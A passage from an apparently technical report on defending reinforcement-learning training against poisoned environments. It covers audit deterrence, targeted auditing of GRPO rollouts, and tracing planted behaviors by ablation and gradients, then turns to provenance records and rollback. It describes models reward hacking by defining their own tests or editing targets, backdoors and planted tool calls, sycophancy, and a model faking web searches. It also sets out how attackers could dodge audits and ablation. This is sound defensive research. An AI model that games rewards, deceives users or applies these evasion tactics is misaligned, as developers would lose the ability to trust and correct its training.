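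*Timely inspection and deterrence* gives the condition for this, which is that breaking the rule must have a lower expected payoff than obeying it. Suppose a supplier gains *G* from undetected poison and loses *L* if caught, compared with honest business, and the developer detects poison with probability *q*. The supplier is better off honest when (1 − *q*)*G* − *qL* is below zero, or:

*q* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

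If an attacker would lose nine times as much by being caught as they would gain by succeeding, a detection probability just above 10 percent is enough to deter them. If 2 percent of tasks are poisoned and the auditor never misses one, reaching that probability takes six audits, compared with 149 for a 95 percent chance of detection.

This is also the reason to audit new suppliers more heavily. Suppose poisoning a model is worth $100,000 to an attacker. A 10 percent chance of detection is enough to deter a supplier with $900,000 of future business to lose, but deterring one with only $25,000 to lose takes an 80 percent chance, or 80 audits per delivery. Trusted suppliers still need some audits, because an intruder may have broken into their systems, or they may have built a good reputation to exploit it.

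Deterrence is weaker if a planted flaw can pass for a mistake. Suppose the developer recognizes malice in only one in ten of the planted flaws it finds, and otherwise asks for a repair. The expected penalty falls to a tenth, so in the first example the detection probability needed for deterrence rises from 10 to 53 percent, and the number of audits from six to 37. A large penalty for every flaw would restore the deterrent but also punish honest suppliers, who make many mistakes. And a penalty would do little to deter an attacker who poisons a public repository under a false name or doesn't care about future business.

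As with held-out tasks, the developer should choose the audit sample after delivery, so that the supplier cannot keep those items clean. The choice must also use random numbers that the supplier cannot reproduce, which rules out auditing every hundredth task or computing the selection only from the delivered files.

The timing of audits also matters when a supplier makes many deliveries. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyzes an inspector with a limited number of inspections, facing an opponent who can count them. Suppose there are ten deliveries and two audits, and the supplier plans to poison one delivery. If the supplier would lose as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding, the developer's best strategy is to audit the first delivery with a probability of 18 percent, and the supplier's expected gain is 64 percent of the value of a successful poisoning. If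 the supplier would lose nine times as much by being caught, the developer can audit the first delivery with a probability of only 8 percent, and the supplier's expected gain falls to 17 percent.

Once the supplier knows the audits have run out, it can poison the next delivery without risking an audit. Von Stengel shows that if the inspector can commit in advance to a random schedule, the other side obeys the rule as long as inspections remain. So a developer can benefit from announcing how often it audits, if it keeps the selection secret and its audit budget lasts until the contract ends.

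A developer with several suppliers also has to divide the audit budget among them. *Audit Games* (2013) models a defender who commits to choosing at random among several targets, knowing that the adversary will respond by attacking the most favorable one. The model also accounts for the size of the punishment. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) provides a fast algorithm for finding near-optimal audit rates in a related model. Developers would have to guess what poison is worth to an attacker, so the results are better treated as a guide to relative audit rates than as exact rates.

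### Auditing the rollouts that teach the most

Random selection is hard to evade, but it can be an inefficient way to stop an exploit that is already spreading. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how to allocate a limited audit budget during GRPO training. A verifier that takes little compute scores every rollout, and a stricter one checks some of the rollouts that the first accepted. Their rule audits whole groups of rollouts, starting with the groups that have the fewest accepted rollouts, until the budget runs out.

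GRPO gives the largest advantages to rare successes. In a group of 16, an exploit that is the only accepted rollout has an advantage of +3.75. The advantage of each accepted rollout falls to +0.97 if eight are accepted and +0.25 if 15 are. Catching a lone exploit therefore removes more false training signal than catching one among many accepted rollouts.

The rule also gives a caught exploit a lower reward than an ordinary failure. If success earns *a* and failure earns *b*, a caught exploit earns 2*b* − *a*. In one test environment, success earned 3.5 and failure 0.5, so a caught exploit earned −2.5. Suppose four rollouts in a group of 16 are accepted, and all four are exploits. Cutting their reward to 0.5 would make all 16 rewards equal, and the policy would learn nothing from the group. Cutting it to −2.5 reverses the sign of every advantage, so the policy learns to avoid the exploit.

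Li and colleagues tested the rule in two environments with known loopholes. In one, based on LeetCode programming problems, a response could define its own test function, which the low-compute verifier then ran. In the other, Countdown-Code, the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it could change the target in its solution file. Training started from models that already used the loophole in about a quarter of their rollouts and continued for 40 steps.

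On the LeetCode problems, the audit budget covered a third of the accepted rollouts. Auditing the groups with the fewest accepted rollouts first reduced exploits to nearly zero within about ten steps in all three runs. With the same budget and penalty but a random order of groups, exploits made up 36 to 52 percent of rollouts in the last ten steps, compared with 53 percent without audits. The targeted order also used about half as many audits as the random order, because its budget shrank as the exploits disappeared. In a single comparison on Countdown-Code, exploits made up 0.08 percent of rollouts with the targeted order and 50 percent with the random order.

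Both the penalty for caught exploits and the audit budget had to be large enough. When the researchers gave caught exploits only the ordinary reward for failure, auditing the eight groups with the fewest accepted rollouts at each step left exploits at 46 percent, no better than auditing eight random groups. With the penalty, the same selection cut exploits to 0.04 percent. On the LeetCode problems, auditing 10 percent of accepted rollouts failed in both runs, and auditing 20 percent succeeded in both. The models had only 3 to 4 billion parameters, and the strict verifier was reliable and easy to run, which is often not the case.

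The rule suits accidental exploits because they do most damage on hard tasks, where few honest rollouts succeed. A supplier who knows the rule can put the poison in tasks that the policy usually solves. Suppose a training step has eight groups with four accepted rollouts each and eight groups with 12. That makes 128 accepted rollouts, so a budget of a third allows 42 audits. The first 32 go to the groups with four, and the remaining 10 are too few to cover even one group with 12. Each group with 12 has about an 11 percent chance of an audit, compared with about a third if the order were random.

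The model learns more slowly from poison in those groups, since an exploit that is one of 12 accepted rollouts has an advantage of only +0.56, but the supplier can make up for this with more tasks. Li and colleagues saw a similar weakness without an attacker. In the runs without the extra penalty, the share of exploits in groups with at least 12 accepted rollouts rose from about half to more than 80 percent, and the targeted audits lost their advantage. A developer can reduce the risk by reserving part of the audit budget for groups chosen at random.

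### Using audit results to correct training

Penalizing a caught exploit can also make correct answers less likely, because similar responses share much of the same wording and reasoning. Moya and colleagues designed their projected audit correction to avoid this. Let *g* be the direction in which the policy's parameters would move to raise the verifier's acceptance rate fastest, and *h* the direction that would raise the probability of the wrong answers the audits found. The method adds this correction to the update:

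*u* = −*λ* (*h* − ((*h* · *g*) / (*g* · *g*)) *g*)

The minus sign moves the policy away from the wrong answers, and *λ* sets how strongly. The term after the inner minus sign removes the part of *h* that points along *g*, so for a small step the correction does not change how fast the acceptance rate rises. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, any probability the correction takes from accepted wrong answers therefore goes to correct ones. In a simplified test, a correction without this adjustment at first made both wrong and correct answers less likely.

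The correction from audits has to be stronger than the pressure from the verifier's rewards, and the audited responses have to be representative of the errors the policy is making. Auditing a quarter of accepted responses was enough in the digit-replacement experiment because the exploit was common. If a planted behavior appears in only one accepted response per step, an audit of a random quarter misses it in three steps out of four, and those steps reinforce it without correction.

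Developers can instead replace the training verifier with a trusted one at regular intervals. Egashira and colleagues prevented a collapse by using a perfect verifier on every second step. Using it on only every tenth step slowed the collapse but didn't prevent it, though this was mostly enough where the flaw had caused accuracy to level off too low.

The trigger usually survived on either schedule. Once every response contained it, the flawed verifier gave every rollout the same reward, so the policy learned nothing from those steps. It then learned only from the perfect verifier, which rewarded correct answers with or without the trigger. An attacker who wants the behavior and doesn't care about arithmetic would still succeed, and the developer would see only that accuracy had recovered.

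Li and colleagues' penalty nearly eliminated the behavior. In the last ten steps on the LeetCode problems, fewer than 0.4 percent of responses defined their own test function under the targeted rule, compared with 84 to 95 percent when the order of audits was random. These counts include responses that also solved the problem correctly. But the penalty worked because many of the responses that used the loophole were wrong, so the strict verifier rejected them. If a planted behavior appears only alongside correct answers, a strict verifier that checks only the answers will accept those responses, and the penalty will not apply.

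## How can a changed behavior be traced to the environment that taught it?

An audit can miss poison whose effects appear only in the finished model. Suppose the model starts recommending one company's products, or calling a tool for no good reason, and any of several hundred environments could have taught it to. The developer needs to know which one did to repair the model and decide which supplier to drop.

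The most dependable method is to retrain the model without a suspected environment and see whether the behavior disappears. By testing environments in groups, a developer can find the one responsible among 1,000 with ten retrainings, provided that no other environment contributed and each retraining gives a clear result. Estimates based on gradients need no retraining, but they did not reliably identify the responsible rollouts in an experiment where the researcher already knew which ones they were. Even a correct result can mislead, because a clean environment can amplify a behavior planted earlier. The evidence comes from behaviors that researchers planted and from OpenAI's accounts of accidental ones, and none of it involves a malicious supplier.

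### Retraining without a suspect

Retraining a model without part of its training data is called ablation. The developer measures how often the behavior appears, removes one environment, retrains the model from the same starting point and measures again.

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) used ablation on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". Ten fine-tuning examples gave the model the association, and a planted bonus during GRPO then rewarded some of the rollouts that contained "QZXBT". Removing the rollouts that had received the bonus lowered the share of test prompts that produced the word by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Any removal changes the training somewhat, so the experiment needed a control. Removing the same number of other rollouts, chosen at random, did not change the share.

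In the first run, the model still produced the word on about 65 percent of test prompts after the removal, because it had already learned to do so from the fine-tuning examples. The ablation therefore measured only what reinforcement learning had added.

Chance also has a large effect. In the main experiment, Nautiyal trained three models with identical settings, and they gave the word on 100, 40 and 70 percent of the test prompts. A developer who saw a 30-point drop after a single ablation could not be sure that removing the environment caused it.

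### Halving the list of suspects

Removing 1,000 environments one at a time to find the one that taught a behavior could take 1,000 retrainings. In group testing, the developer instead retrains without 500 of them. If the behavior disappears, the environment that taught it is among those 500, and otherwise it is among the rest. Each retraining halves the list, and since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, ten retrainings are enough.

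The ten retrainings can also run at the same time. The developer numbers the environments from 0 to 999 and writes each number as ten binary digits. The first run leaves out every environment whose first digit is 1, the second run leaves out those whose second digit is 1, and so on. If the behavior disappears only in runs 2, 3 and 10, the environment that taught it is number 0110000001, or 385. One more run that leaves out only that environment confirms the result.

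A single misleading retraining sends the search to the wrong environment. If each retraining has a 10 percent chance of giving a misleading result, all ten are right only 35 percent of the time. Repeating each one so that it runs three times, and taking the majority result, raises this to 75 percent but takes 30 retrainings. Running each one five times raises it to 92 percent but takes 50.

Group testing can also fail when two environments contributed to the behavior. The result depends on whether the developer removes the suspect environments from the full training set or trains only on them.

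| How the two environments act | Remove suspects, keep everything else | Train only on suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough to teach the behavior | Fails, because the other one still teaches it | Finds one of them |
| The behavior needs both | Finds one of them | Fails once the search separates them |

An attacker who expects ablation can poison two environments, each of which is enough to teach the behavior, so that removing only one leaves the behavior in place. The developer can respond by removing all of a supplier's environments together, but this fails if the attacker sells through several companies.

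The second environment can be clean. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at programming tasks, each with a prompt that described passing the grading script as the only goal. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned responses to 7 percent of test questions with that prompt, about the same as before training. The rate rose to 16 percent when clean examples with an ordinary prompt made up 80 percent of the data.

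Clarke and colleagues argue that the poisoned examples alone do not separate the trigger from the task, so the model associates the behavior with the task. The clean examples show the same kind of task without the trigger, so the model learns to associate the behavior with the trigger instead. Removing the clean data would therefore weaken the backdoor, and an ablation could lead the developer to blame the honest supplier of that data. The study used small models and supervised fine-tuning, and it is unknown whether the same thing happens in RLVR.

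### Shorter and smaller retrainings

A developer who saved checkpoints during training can avoid repeating the whole run. Suppose a run lasted 1,000 steps, and tests of the checkpoints show that the behavior became common between steps 600 and 700. The developer can restart from step 600, leave out half of the suspected environments and train for only 100 steps. Ten of these partial runs take 1,000 steps, compared with 10,000 for ten full runs.

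However, the checkpoint keeps everything the model learned in the first 600 steps. If one environment taught the behavior weakly at step 200 and another made it common at step 650, comparing the branches will identify only the second.

Retraining a smaller model also takes less compute, but this only works if the smaller model learns the behavior too. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), the same kind of poison had a stronger effect on larger models, so a small model might not show the behavior.

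Developers can also build the tracing into the model. In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model to associate its responses with tags that name the dataset responsible. They report accurate tracing through several stages of training. But developers have to add the tags before training, when there may be no sign that anything is wrong.

### Estimating influence from gradients

Gradient-based attribution tries to calculate what ablation would show, without retraining. Let *B* measure how likely the model is to show the behavior, and let *L*(*z*) be the model's training loss on example *z*. The influence function estimates how much *B* would change if the example counted slightly more in training:

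Influence(*z*) = −∇*B* · *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

The gradient ∇*B* is the direction in which changing the parameters would raise *B* fastest, and −∇*L*(*z*) is the direction in which training on the example moves them. If the two directions are similar, training on the example strengthens the behavior. The matrix *H* contains the second derivatives of the total loss, and its inverse adjusts for how much each parameter change would raise that loss.

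*H* has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it would have more than two billion billion entries. Nautiyal describes two common ways to avoid using the full matrix. TracIn drops *H* and adds up the products of the two gradients at several checkpoints. TRAK compresses the gradients with random projections and makes an approximate adjustment in the smaller space.

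In GRPO, the push from a rollout also depends on its advantage *A*. With learning rate *η*, and with *π* as the probability that the policy assigns to the rollout, one update changes *B* by roughly:

*η* × *A* × (∇*B* · ∇log *π*)

Suppose a model has only two parameters and ∇*B* is (2, 1). If a rollout from one environment moves the parameters by (0.1, 0), *B* rises by about 0.2. If a rollout from another moves them by (−0.1, 0.2), the effects of the two parameter changes cancel and *B* stays about the same. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) defines influence so that the contributions of all data points add up to the total change. By that definition, an environment's influence is the sum of its rollouts' influences.

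This sum is harder to interpret in reinforcement learning because the policy generates its own training data, whereas in supervised fine-tuning, removing one example leaves the others unchanged. If one environment teaches the policy to call a certain tool, the policy will start calling it in other environments too, and may earn reward there. The sum assigns much of the influence to those other environments, even though the calls would never have happened without the first one. Retraining without the first environment captures this indirect effect.

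*A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) handles the changing data by relating each checkpoint only to the most recent rollouts, which is a narrower task than finding the environment that started the behavior. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) calculates an influence score for each rollout in PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO, but uses them to filter out faulty reasoning during training.

### A test with a known cause

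Nautiyal's planted word provided a test of these methods, because the records showed which rollouts had received the bonus. The bonus applied only during the first 200 of 1,000 steps. When the methods ranked the training steps by influence, 38 to 42 percent of the rollouts they selected had received the bonus, compared with about 9 percent by chance.

But ranking the steps by gradient size, without using any information about the behavior, did about as well, at 39 to 42 percent. The bonus made rewards differ within groups, so it also produced large gradients. Among the early steps in which the model was learning anything, every method performed about as well as random selection, so the methods had identified when the model was learning but not which rollouts taught it the word.

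Nautiyal then tested whether gradients could distinguish responses containing the word from other responses to the same prompt, after adjusting for each response's probability under the model. Random guessing would rank a pair correctly half the time. The main method ranked 49, 62 and 63 percent of pairs correctly in the three models. On a new set of responses from the second model, the method's score fell from 62 to 53 percent, which is indistinguishable from chance.

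The gradient from the planted word alone pointed toward the behavior in all three models, but in a whole response the gradients from the other words outweigh it. Scoring short passages may therefore work better than scoring whole rollouts, although Nautiyal tried this on only one made-up word.

No one has tested whether gradients can identify the right environment among hundreds. Summing gradients over thousands of rollouts would reduce some of the noise, but an environment whose tasks often produce mixed rewards would still have large gradients, regardless of what it taught. A developer should at least check that a method does better than ranking environments by gradient size. For a visible behavior such as a strange word, it is simpler to search the logs for rewarded responses that contain it. In Nautiyal's experiment, that search would have found nearly all the responsible rollouts.

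### How training selects a behavior

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give an exact formula for how much a behavior spreads in one update. It is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection:

Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*)

*T* is the average level of the behavior, *s* is 1 for a response that shows it and 0 otherwise, and *ω* is the response's probability after the update divided by its probability before. If 10 percent of responses show the behavior and the update makes each of them 1.2 times as likely, the covariance of *s* and *ω* is 0.02 and *T* rises to 12 percent.

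A test of the formula used a small model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The formula closely predicted this change.

All the rewards in that experiment were correct, so a developer looking for the cause would find no flaw in the verifier. The developer would have to notice, for example by comparing average advantages, that following the suggestion tended to earn reward in that environment. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a related method for measuring which training pressures make a behavior more common.

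The formula also implies that a rare behavior can spread this way, but one that never appears cannot, however well it would be rewarded. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a behavior's frequency before reinforcement learning, combined with how much the reward favored it, predicted its later frequency better than the initial frequency alone.

### When the environment only amplified the behavior

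Tracing a changed behavior can lead to an environment that was not poisoned, because the behavior may have been planted earlier. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plant a habit of calling an attacker's tool, which always gave correct answers. After fine-tuning, the models called the tool on at most 0.2 percent of inputs. Reinforcement learning with clean data, rewards and training code then raised the rate to between 40 and 98 percent on inputs like those in training, and to between 13 and 30 percent on held-out inputs.

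A developer who tested the fine-tuned model on 100 prompts would have had at least an 82 percent chance of seeing no tool calls. The behavior would then seem to have begun during reinforcement learning. Removing the environments where the tool was most useful would make the behavior rarer, which would seem to confirm that those environments were poisoned.

The tool's answers could also teach the model preferences, such as for a particular brand, that remained when it made no tool calls. Zhang used language models as auditors, but only 4.5 percent of their alarms were correct, even after repeated improvements to their instructions.

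The developer can also test whether the environment planted the behavior or amplified one already present in the starting model, by repeating reinforcement learning from a model that was not trained on the suspect fine-tuning data. If the behavior still appears, the environment can teach it alone. If it disappears, and also disappears when the original starting model is trained without the suspect environment, the behavior needed both the data and the environment.

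Reinforcement learning does not amplify every planted behavior. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), fine-tuning a model on faulty solutions to math problems made it less accurate. Reinforcement learning with GRPO on correct data then restored nearly all of its accuracy, even when every fine-tuning example had been faulty. *Kerkoporta* (2026) planted a backdoor in coding models. The attack succeeded 94.8 percent of the time before 12 steps of clean reinforcement learning and 96.2 percent of the time afterward.

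Rewards explain most of the difference. Training suppresses faulty reasoning because it leads to wrong answers, whereas Zhang's tool led to right ones. *PRIOR* (2026) found the same pattern without an attacker. Reinforcement learning kept tool calls when they succeeded more often than answering without the tool. A backdoor that stays inactive on clean tasks doesn't affect the reward for them, which probably explains why the one in *Kerkoporta* hardly changed.

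The cause can also predate fine-tuning, in which case removing environments one by one would not find it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports that poisoning 0.1 percent of the pretraining text planted a backdoor that survived every later training stage, including RLVR. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the backdoor worked about 92 percent of the time when the trigger was an ordinary file path in the user's request.

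### Behaviors that OpenAI has traced

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users and agree with them too readily. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping the flattery in check. This was an early assessment, and the new reward came from user feedback rather than a verifier, but the case shows how a combination of changes can produce a behavior that testing each change separately would not reveal.

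OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures in unrelated answers to a single reward, which was for an optional "Nerdy" personality and accidentally favored creature metaphors. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that uses of "goblin" rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions, about 78 times as many per response as everything else. *Where the goblins came from*, a summary of the findings, reports that the reward favored creature metaphors in 76.2 percent of audited datasets.

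The habit continued after OpenAI found its cause. The Deep Feed's *OpenAI traces goblin quirk in GPT-5 models to personality training feedback loop* (2026) reports that the behavior had leaked into broader training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says that the company removed the reward and filtered the data, but had already started training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause. That model mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. A developer who removes a poisoned environment may likewise need to remove training data that the affected model wrote.

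In a third case, described in an OpenAI passage that the forum user Jayjader quotes, GPT-5.1 learned to use the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. OpenAI blames a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools. This behavior made up most of the model's deception after release. OpenAI's system card for a later model, *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, still includes a test for it.

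Some changes have no obvious single source. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how they were being graded or overseen as reinforcement learning continued, across many kinds of environment. If many environments each reward a behavior a little, removing any one of them will barely change the behavior.

### Behavior that nobody knows to measure

All of these methods require measuring the behavior. OpenAI's checks before the GPT-4o update did not include a sycophancy test, although some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that the company measured the creature words after a safety researcher asked to include them in a study of the chatbot's verbal habits. Both behaviors appeared in ordinary conversations, where people could notice them.

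A backdoor with an unknown trigger gives no such warning, and ablation cannot detect a difference until someone finds the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for the trigger by comparing a suspect model's parameters with those of its original version and at least five clean fine-tuned versions, without running the suspect model. That approach applies to supervised fine-tuning, and it is unknown whether a trigger learned in RLVR leaves similar traces.

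## What records make it possible to undo a poisoned training run?

Once a developer has traced a planted behavior to an environment, removing that environment stops further damage but leaves the behavior in the model. The most thorough repair is to roll back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, from before the poison arrived and train again without it. To do this, the developer must know when the poisoned version of the environment entered training and still have a checkpoint from before then.

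Software engineers have standards for recording where code came from and detecting later changes to it, but no registry of reinforcement learning environments is known to apply them fully. Such records can prove where an environment came from and that it hasn't been altered since, but not that it is harmless. The evidence here consists of standards, proposals and experiments on exploits that models found on their own, and none of it involves a deliberately poisoned environment.

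### What the manifest has to hold

A provenance manifest for an environment needs the following entries. A container image is a packaged copy of the software the environment runs in, and a commit is a saved version of a code repository.

| Entry | Why the developer needs it |
|---|---|
| Supplier and author | To find everything else from the same source |
| Digest of the container image | To confirm which software actually ran |
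| Commit of the verifier | To recover the exact scoring code and see who changed it |
| Hashes of the task text, tests and reference answers | To detect a changed task or answer when the code is the same |
| Version and prompt of any judge model | To explain scores that change when the environment has not |
| Sampling weight | To reproduce the mix of tasks |
| Dates and training steps of admission and every change | To choose the right checkpoint |
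| For every rollout: environment version, reward and training step | To find the first update that used the poisoned version |

The rollout log takes little space. With 256 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt, a 10,000-step run produces about 20 million entries. At 200 bytes per entry, the log is about 4 gigabytes, a quarter of the size of an 8-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter.

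Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) list several of these entries in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*. They want developers to record the data, its version and how training sampled it, along with the code, software, settings, hardware and output files of each run. Their list is for model training in general, so it doesn't include judge models or individual rollouts.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a digest. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same digest, but changing one reference answer from 42 to 41 gives a completely different one. A developer who kept only the digest can check later whether a file has changed. Hashing a whole file of answers is better than hashing each answer separately, because anyone could recover a short numerical answer by hashing every likely number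 and comparing the results.

An intruder who can replace a file may also be able to replace the digest stored beside it. Digital signatures address this. The supplier signs the digest with a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the holder of the secret key signed that exact digest.

The developer also has to protect the rollout log, because scoring code that can write to it could erase evidence. The training system should write the log outside the environment's sandbox. If each entry includes the hash of the previous one, changes to old entries can be detected because the hashes no longer match.

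### Standards from ordinary software

A signature is more useful when it covers a specific claim. The in-toto *Statement layer specification* defines a format for such claims, called attestations. Each one lists the files it covers by name and digest, then gives the type of claim and the claim itself. For an environment, an attestation might list the verifier file and claim that it came from a particular commit. Tan and colleagues point out that the digest prevents anyone from attaching the claim to a different file with the same name.

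Sigstore is a project that ties signatures to an identity. Its *Taming the Wild West of ML* introduces a tool for signing machine-learning models. To check a model, the user supplies the signature, the expected identity and the login service that confirms that identity. The tool's developers, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), write in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that it handles models of any format and size. An environment is also a collection of files, so the same approach should work for it.

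SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how well a record of origin resists tampering. SLSA's *Build* describes four levels.

| Level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A record of how the package was built | Catches mistakes, but the record is trivial to forge |
| 2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the record | Prevents tampering after the build |
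| 3 | The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Prevents tampering during the build |

At level 2, a developer who checks the signature will notice if an intruder has replaced an environment on the supplier's download server. Level 3 is needed to stop someone who changes the files during packaging. An employee who writes the poison into the source code can pass at every level. The newest version of the standard, 1.2, adds a track for source code, and SLSA describes that track's second level as focusing on history and provenance.

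A bill of materials lists everything inside a package. Tan and colleagues would use CycloneDX ML-BOM, a format for machine-learning components, and combine it with signatures and scan results at an admission gate that would allow, quarantine or block each item. For example, the gate would quarantine a model from a public hub that has no signature and uses a file format that can run code on loading. They have not yet published results for the gate.

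These lists can be very long. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, found that 48 open-source projects commonly used to build AI systems depend, directly or indirectly, on 11,508 packages. They also argue that SLSA and in-toto cannot represent the ancestry of an AI model, which has many parents from different organizations. An engineer can sometimes verify an ordinary program by rebuilding it and comparing digests, but this doesn't work for a model because training doesn't produce the same parameters twice.

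### What environment registries record

The registries that distribute training environments have adopted some of these practices. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a report on the model of that name, describes the Environments Hub, an open registry where each environment is a separate package whose software dependencies can have fixed versions. Prime Intellect's documentation, *Environments Hub*, explains how to install a numbered version of an environment. When someone uploads an environment, the registry checks the code's style, loads the environment and runs a small evaluation. These checks catch broken environments but don't test for poisoning.

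OpenEnv, a joint project of Hugging Face and Meta, has a more complete proposal. *RFC008 Environment auto validation*, by zkwentz, jspisak and Darktex, reports more than 4,000 environments on the project's hub and proposes eleven acceptance tests. One requires two builds from the same source to have the same digest. Another requires a valid signature and a readable bill of materials.

That would cover the container image, but the tests do not require separate records of the reference answers, the judge model's version or the rewards given during training. zkwentz and colleagues also want environments to resist reward hacking, although none of the eleven tests checks for it. The last test is a training run of about 500 steps to see whether a model can learn from the environment, and a poisoned environment could easily pass it.

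### What a valid signature leaves open

A dishonest supplier can sign a poisoned environment, build it reproducibly and list every component correctly, so that it passes all the checks. Tan and colleagues likewise warn that integrity checks cannot rule out backdoors.

Honest suppliers can also sign something harmful if an attacker gets into their systems. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attack on LiteLLM, a software package for calling language models. In early 2026, attackers used a compromised component in its build and release system to publish a version that stole cloud credentials. LiteLLM is ordinary software, but attackers could compromise an environment supplier in the same way.

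Provenance is still useful against a dishonest supplier once someone has found the poison. If the manifests list authors and commits, the developer can look up every other environment that contains the same person's work. A signature also makes it harder for the supplier to deny having delivered the file, which matters if the supplier could lose a contract.

### Rolling back a run

Suppose a developer plans a 10,000-step run and saves a checkpoint every 500 steps. A poisoned version of an environment enters training just after step 4,000, and the developer discovers it at step 9,000. The last clean checkpoint is from step 4,000, so the developer has to repeat 5,000 steps. Finishing the run takes 15,000 steps in total, 50% more than planned.

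How far back the developer has to go depends on the records.

| What the records show | Restart from step | Steps to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The poisoned version entered just after step 4,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| It entered then, but no rollout used it until step 4,620 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Only that the supplier's first task appeared at step 1,200 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Nothing about when it entered | 0 | 9,000 |

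Good records do not help if the checkpoint needed to undo the poisoning has been deleted. A developer who keeps only the five most recent checkpoints to save storage would have none from before step 7,000.

The checkpoint must include the model's parameters, the optimizer's state, the position in the task list and the state of the random number generators, and the developer should restore all of them from step 4,000. Optimizers such as Adam keep running averages of past gradients, and averages saved at step 9,000 would carry some influence from the poisoned rollouts into the new run. Anything the later model produced is also suspect, including training data it wrote and difficulty ratings based on its success rate.

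The restored policy has to make new attempts at the clean tasks as well. Repeating the old updates without the poisoned rollouts would save computing time, but it doesn't work, because every rollout after the first poisoned update came from a policy that the poison had already changed.

### Why the second attempt will differ

The repeated steps will not produce the model the developer would have had without the poison. Removing an environment changes the mix of tasks. Graphics chips also introduce small numerical differences, because they round numbers and, when working in parallel, don't always add them in the same order, which can change the last digit of the result.

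Reinforcement learning magnifies these differences. If rounding changes one word of a rollout, the rest of the response, the reward and the next update may change too. Every later rollout then comes from a slightly different policy. Such runs can end up far apart. Nautiyal's three models, for example, differed widely in how often they gave the planted word despite identical settings.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends identifying container images by hash and recording an environment's random seeds, so that researchers can replay any recorded attempt exactly. Its advice is for benchmarks, but it would also help a developer investigate a suspicious rollout. Replaying one attempt is much easier than reproducing thousands of updates, so after a rollback the developer has to rerun the evaluations and also test for the planted behavior, in case it was already present at step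 4,000.

### Environments that change during training

Developers often edit environments during a run, as the Avalon-M1 team did with its 305 fixes. This makes it harder to know which version produced a given reward.

Logging the digest of the files that actually ran identifies them even if the files later change under the same version number or label. Prime Intellect's *env install* explains that when a developer installs an environment from a local folder, code changes take effect immediately. Two rollouts can then have the same version number but different verifiers. In an example for OpenEnv environments, Prime Intellect labels the container image "latest", which can refer to a different image after the next build.

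Edits to a verifier can also corrupt the training signal. Suppose a developer makes a verifier stricter after it has scored four of the eight rollouts in a group. The later rollouts will tend to get lower rewards for work of the same quality, so GRPO will push the model toward the earlier ones. Switching versions between training steps is safer because no group is partly scored then.

Outside services are harder to control. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent in three months, and users could not select the older version. If a judge model changed that much during a run, the developer could not score the repeated rollouts the same way. Keeping a local copy of the judge avoids this. If the developer cannot copy a service, they can at least log every request and reply.

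Edits to the environments also complicate the rollback. The versions in use at step 4,000 may contain faults that the developer fixed by step 9,000, and restoring those versions would bring the faults back. The developer will usually want the newer versions, after checking that none of them includes code from the poisoned environment.

### Training the behavior away

The developer could train the model further by rewarding normal behavior on prompts that contain the trigger. This can take far less computing time than a rollback. In the example, 500 steps of corrective training would be a tenth of the 5,000 steps that a rollback repeats.

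Training a backdoor out of a model requires knowing the trigger, because clean training that doesn't include the trigger can leave the backdoor almost unchanged, as in *Kerkoporta*. Even when the trigger is known, the model may learn to behave normally only for that exact wording.

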